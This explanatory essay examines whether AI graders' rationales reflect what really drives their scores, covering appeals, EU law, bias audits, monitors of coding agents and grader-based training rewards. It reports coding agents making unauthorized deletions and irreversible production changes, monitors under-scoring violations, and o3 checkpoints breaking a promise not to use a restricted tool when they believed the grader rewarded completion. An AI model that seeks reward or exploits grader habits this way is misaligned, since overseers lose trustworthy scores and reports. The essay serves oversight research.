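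To help people find errors, it makes sense to show them the cited passage in context before the grader's argument about it. People seem willing to use such evidence. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants gave the underlying evidence more weight than anything else, with or without an explanation.

### Contesting a grade

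When a student appeals against a score of 2, a competent marker can judge whether the essay deserves it by checking the cited reason against the rubric, regardless of how the grader reached the score. But if the student wants to know whether the grader treated her fairly, or what to change to get a better mark, the citation also has to be faithful, meaning that it gives the grader's actual reason. If the grader cited a missing source but based the score on something else, she could add the source, resubmit the essay and get another 2.

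Human markers may not meet this standard either. Talsania and colleagues (2026) reconstructed scores from 400 grading records by ten human tutors, with some of the information removed. Removing rubric information changed the reconstructed scores, but removing the cited passages barely changed them.

Reconstructing a score is weaker evidence than re-grading, because it shows how well the remaining record predicts the score, and the tutor may have reached that score in another way. Suppose a tutor reads the sentence about the trial, decides that it meets the standard for a 4, and writes "specific evidence: level 4" beside the quotation. Anyone can reconstruct the 4 from the note alone, so the reconstruction depends heavily on the note and is unaffected by deleting the quotation, even though the tutor wrote the note because of the quoted sentence. To find out whether the sentence mattered, the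 researchers would have to give the tutor the essay without it, but a tutor who remembers the first version can't mark the second one afresh.

An AI grader can grade the same answer again without being influenced by its earlier grade, because it starts each session with no memory of the last. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had language models regrade exam answers after removing parts of the rubric. Removing the criteria and level descriptions but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer too, scores rose and the judges' reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 is perfect consistency. These graders therefore depended heavily on the official answer and hardly at all on the criteria or level descriptions. A record of their finished grades, full of references to criteria and levels, could easily have suggested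 that they relied mainly on those.

If Talsania's result reflects how the tutors really marked, it would be unfair to reject an AI grader just because its quotations don't fully determine its scores. The grader should be compared with human markers on the same essays. But it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from the machine, because testing it takes little time or money and because a single grader may mark every student in a country. A hidden fault would then affect all of them in the same way, whereas ten tutors will have at least partly different faults.

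### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organizations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

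Many essay graders fall into the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives the example of a system that evaluates assignments and proposes grades that count towards a final evaluation. A tool that looks for anomalies in teachers' past grading can be exempt, and a language app that students use on their own is outside the category. Having a teacher approve each mark doesn't take a grader out of the category. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement is irrelevant to the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines.

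A mark that decides a university place is much more likely to meet the article's threshold than a mark for one piece of homework. The article doesn't mention quotations or faithfulness, and it doesn't require an organization to test its explanation. Still, there is a good argument that a passage with no influence on the mark isn't a "main element" of the decision. The consumer organization BEUC similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must allow people to challenge decisions effectively.

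It is unclear when students' right to an explanation begins. Sozialministerium (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gives the date as 2 August 2026. The Act's amended *Article 113* keeps that as the general date, and Article 86, which grants the right, isn't among the listed exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify educational graders as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Students may have had the right since August 2026, or they may be unable to use it until the classification rules apply, because no educational grader legally counts as high-risk before then.

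A grader already in service when the postponed rules begin will come under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

Students may also have rights under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An AlgoSoc commentary argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent and the new right covers only high-risk systems.

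### Auditing for bias

An auditor looking for bias needs citations that leave out nothing important. Suppose she examines 100 essays by non-native speakers that an AI grader scored on only one criterion, "supports the main claim with specific evidence". She reads every rationale. The quotations are accurate, the reasons fit the rubric, and no rationale mentions the students' English, so she reports that she found no bias.

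A second auditor has the essays rewritten in idiomatic English with the same arguments and evidence. Teachers mark both versions for evidence and give them the same marks. She then runs the grader again, with these imaginary results:

| Version | Mean mark | Rationales with a correct and sound citation | Rationales that mention the English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6 | 97 of 100 | 0 |
| Original, graded again | 2.6 | 98 of 100 | 0 |
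| Idiomatic English | 3.2 | 98 of 100 | 0 |

The students' phrasing lowers their scores by 0.6 points on a criterion that doesn't cover phrasing. The grader gives the original high-street essay a 2, citing the missing source for the 12 per cent figure, and gives the idiomatic version a 3, citing the figure itself as specific evidence. Both versions include the figure without a source, so both citations are correct and both reasons are sound, but the phrasing affected which reason the grader used.

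The first auditor wouldn't have found the influence by reading 10,000 rationales instead of 100, because none of them mentions it. This risk is realistic, since the judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* often followed a label without mentioning it. Reading rationales can still uncover a bias when the grader's rationale mentions it, as happened when the judge in Brown's study deferred to a supposed expert, but it can't establish that there is no bias.

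### Monitoring AI agents

Developers also use AI graders to monitor other AI systems. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as monitors of coding agents, which write and run software. The team took real coding sessions and had a language model insert a failure into each, such as a password left in a file or an unauthorized deletion. The monitors read the full records of 2,904 altered sessions and scored each failure's severity from 1 to 10.

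Several other models, which knew what the inserted failure was, produced a reference score for each session. These scores matched the team's judgement in 99 of the 100 cases it reviewed by hand. Scores from the best monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. Since the reference scores also came from language models, this correlation partly measures agreement between models.

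Apollo Research required every monitor to write a detailed, structured rationale but didn't test whether the rationales were faithful. It compared monitors with and without private reasoning and found that the reasoning improved the small models but made little difference to the strongest ones. Apollo suggests that the required rationale may already provide most of the benefit of reasoning, but the study had no runs without the rationale to confirm this. The monitors typically first stated a score 60–80% of the way through their output, so the text after that point can't have influenced that score.

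A reviewer who knows only what evidence a monitor cited may be unable to tell whether its score was low or high. In one case, the cited evidence was a website token (a string that identifies the site to another service) that an agent had saved in a configuration file. The agent had correctly noted that tokens of this type are public by design. The reference score was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a 1, Claude Sonnet 5 a 3, GPT-5.5 a 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano an 8. The GPT models acknowledged that the token gave little access but still treated its exposure as serious.

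This matters because monitoring systems often use a threshold. If people review only sessions that score 7 or more, GPT-5.5's score would send them this harmless session. In another case, an agent assigned to fix a bug ran a full production process and made changes that were hard to reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly described the violation in its rationale but gave it a 2 for "only trivial benign impact", against a reference score of 8. Under the same threshold, no one would have read that rationale.

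To help a reviewer find the relevant moment in a long session, a monitor's citation therefore needs only to be correct. But the score determines which sessions nobody reviews, so the score needs to have the right basis. Pawar's experiment with prompt-risk ratings gives reason for caution, since the risks that models cited most often weren't the ones that influenced their ratings most.

Apollo Research's data would suit a test of faithfulness unusually well, because the team inserted each failure and could score the same session without the insertion. If a monitor gives a session an 8 because of the inserted password it cites, the score should fall sharply when the team restores the original, harmless line. As a control, the team could insert a line of the same length that contains no secret.

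### Supplying a training signal

In the usual form of reinforcement learning with an AI grader, the model in training writes several responses to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The simplest version changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(s(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

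Here $J$ is the expected score, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response, $s(y)$ is its score and $b$ is the average score for that prompt. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over responses. If a response scores above average, the update makes it more likely. The grader's rationale doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect training only by changing the score.

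Suppose the grader has the hidden habit from the first section, giving a 4 to anything over 600 words and a 2 to anything shorter. It scores four responses:

| Response | Score | What the rationale cites | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 words, strong evidence | 4 | The evidence | +1 |
| 900 words, mostly padding | 4 | A vague remark about "studies" | +1 |
| 400 words, strong evidence | 2 | A missing source | −1 |
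| 400 words, no evidence | 2 | The lack of evidence | −1 |

Every rationale is about evidence, but training encourages a padded response as strongly as a long, well-supported one, and it discourages a short response with strong evidence. The model would therefore learn to write more, while a developer who reads the rationales would expect it to learn to support its claims.

A model can pick up a habit like this without any notion of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking models, which go further and act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the right things, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want.

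To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows which authority the model follows. A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

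$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model shows behaviour $f$. $G_f$ means that the model has learned that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that it has learned that the other authority prefers the opposite. Opposing the two authorities helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that the documents merely brought $f$ to the model's attention.

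The researchers applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
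|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mainly on what it believed the grader wanted. On tests of coding style, the gap between the grader and other authorities also tended to grow during training, while the gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little. These were unfinished versions of an old model, so the percentages don't describe released systems. But the researchers expect the tendency to increase as developers scale up this kind of training.

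Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that developers shouldn't expect a capable model to follow a grader's stated reasons when the grader's scores reward something else, although the study didn't examine graders' citations. A reward-seeking model that correctly worked out the 600-word rule would have a reason to exploit it, even if the grader praised evidence in every rationale. Developers therefore need to measure what changes the score, with methods like RATE or RewardExplainer, before using it as a reward.

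### A practical audit

Anyone who can run a grader repeatedly can carry out a basic audit. The procedure proposed below combines the tests from earlier sections, including the deletion tests that Bueno and colleagues applied to rubric scores. Its numbers suit an essay grader that gives marks from 1 to 5.

1. **Sample.** The auditor draws 100 essays at random from those the grader has marked, covering the whole range of marks. She includes high marks as well as low ones, since a grader can give credit for bad reasons too. She fixes the model version, rubric, prompt and settings.
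2. **Measure the noise floor.** She grades each unchanged essay five times, then another five times, always in new sessions. The difference between the two averages shows how much a mark moves when nothing has changed.
3. **Delete the cited evidence.** She removes the passages cited in the original rationale, along with any repetition of the same evidence elsewhere, and grades the essay five more times.
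4. **Run a control.** She repeats this with uncited passages of the same length. She reads a few of the shortened essays to check that they still make sense.
5. **Swap cues.** She labels each essay "written by a professor" for five runs and "written by a pupil" for another five. Where the mark moves by more than the noise floor, she checks whether the rationale mentions the label.

The effect of the citations is

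$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left|\bar{s}_i - \bar{s}_i^{\,\text{cited}}\right| - \left|\bar{s}_i - \bar{s}_i^{\,\text{control}}\right|\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of essays, $\bar{s}_i$ is the average mark for essay $i$ when unchanged, and the other two averages are its marks without the cited passages and without the control passages. The absolute values stop rises and falls from cancelling out. They also turn random variation into apparent change, but this affects both terms, so $E$ should be about zero if the cited passages matter no more than others.

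An imaginary report might look like this:

| Change | Average movement in the mark |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Uncited passages deleted | 0.20 |
| Cited passages deleted | 0.55 |
| Author label swapped | 0.31 |

Here $E$ is 0.35, so the citations usually identify evidence that matters. The label also changes the mark by much more than the noise floor. If the rationales mention the label for only 2 of the 38 essays whose marks clearly moved, the citations are often faithful but seriously incomplete. The auditor should report all four rows with margins of error, because a reader who saw only the 0.55 would overestimate the citations and learn nothing about the label.

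The six sets of runs require 3,000 grades. They would cost between $120 and $1,260 at the prices Apollo Research reports for two of its recommended monitors, $0.04 and $0.42 per grade. Those prices are for coding sessions, which are usually much longer than essays, so the real cost should be lower. The auditor would spend most of her time editing the essays and choosing the cues. Besides the professor label, she should test features that matter to the people the grader marks, such as non-native phrasing.

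A grader whose scores vary little between runs can still be unfair. Apollo Research found that averaging repeated scores from one model removes noise but leaves its bias, while averaging scores from different models lets some of their biases cancel. Models from the same company often make similar errors, so a second grader from another company is a better check.

The averages also can't settle an individual appeal. If a student contests a score of 2, the school should run the deletion test and its control on her essay, perhaps 20 times each, and have a teacher judge whether the cited reason is sound. If the cited reason is that something is missing, such as a source, the school should add it instead of deleting a passage.

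The auditor should keep the tested essays and the teachers' judgements. *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (2026), which examined the grading of physics graphs, suggests reusing such cases after any change to the rubric, prompt or model. An update could change what affects the marks without changing how the rationales read.
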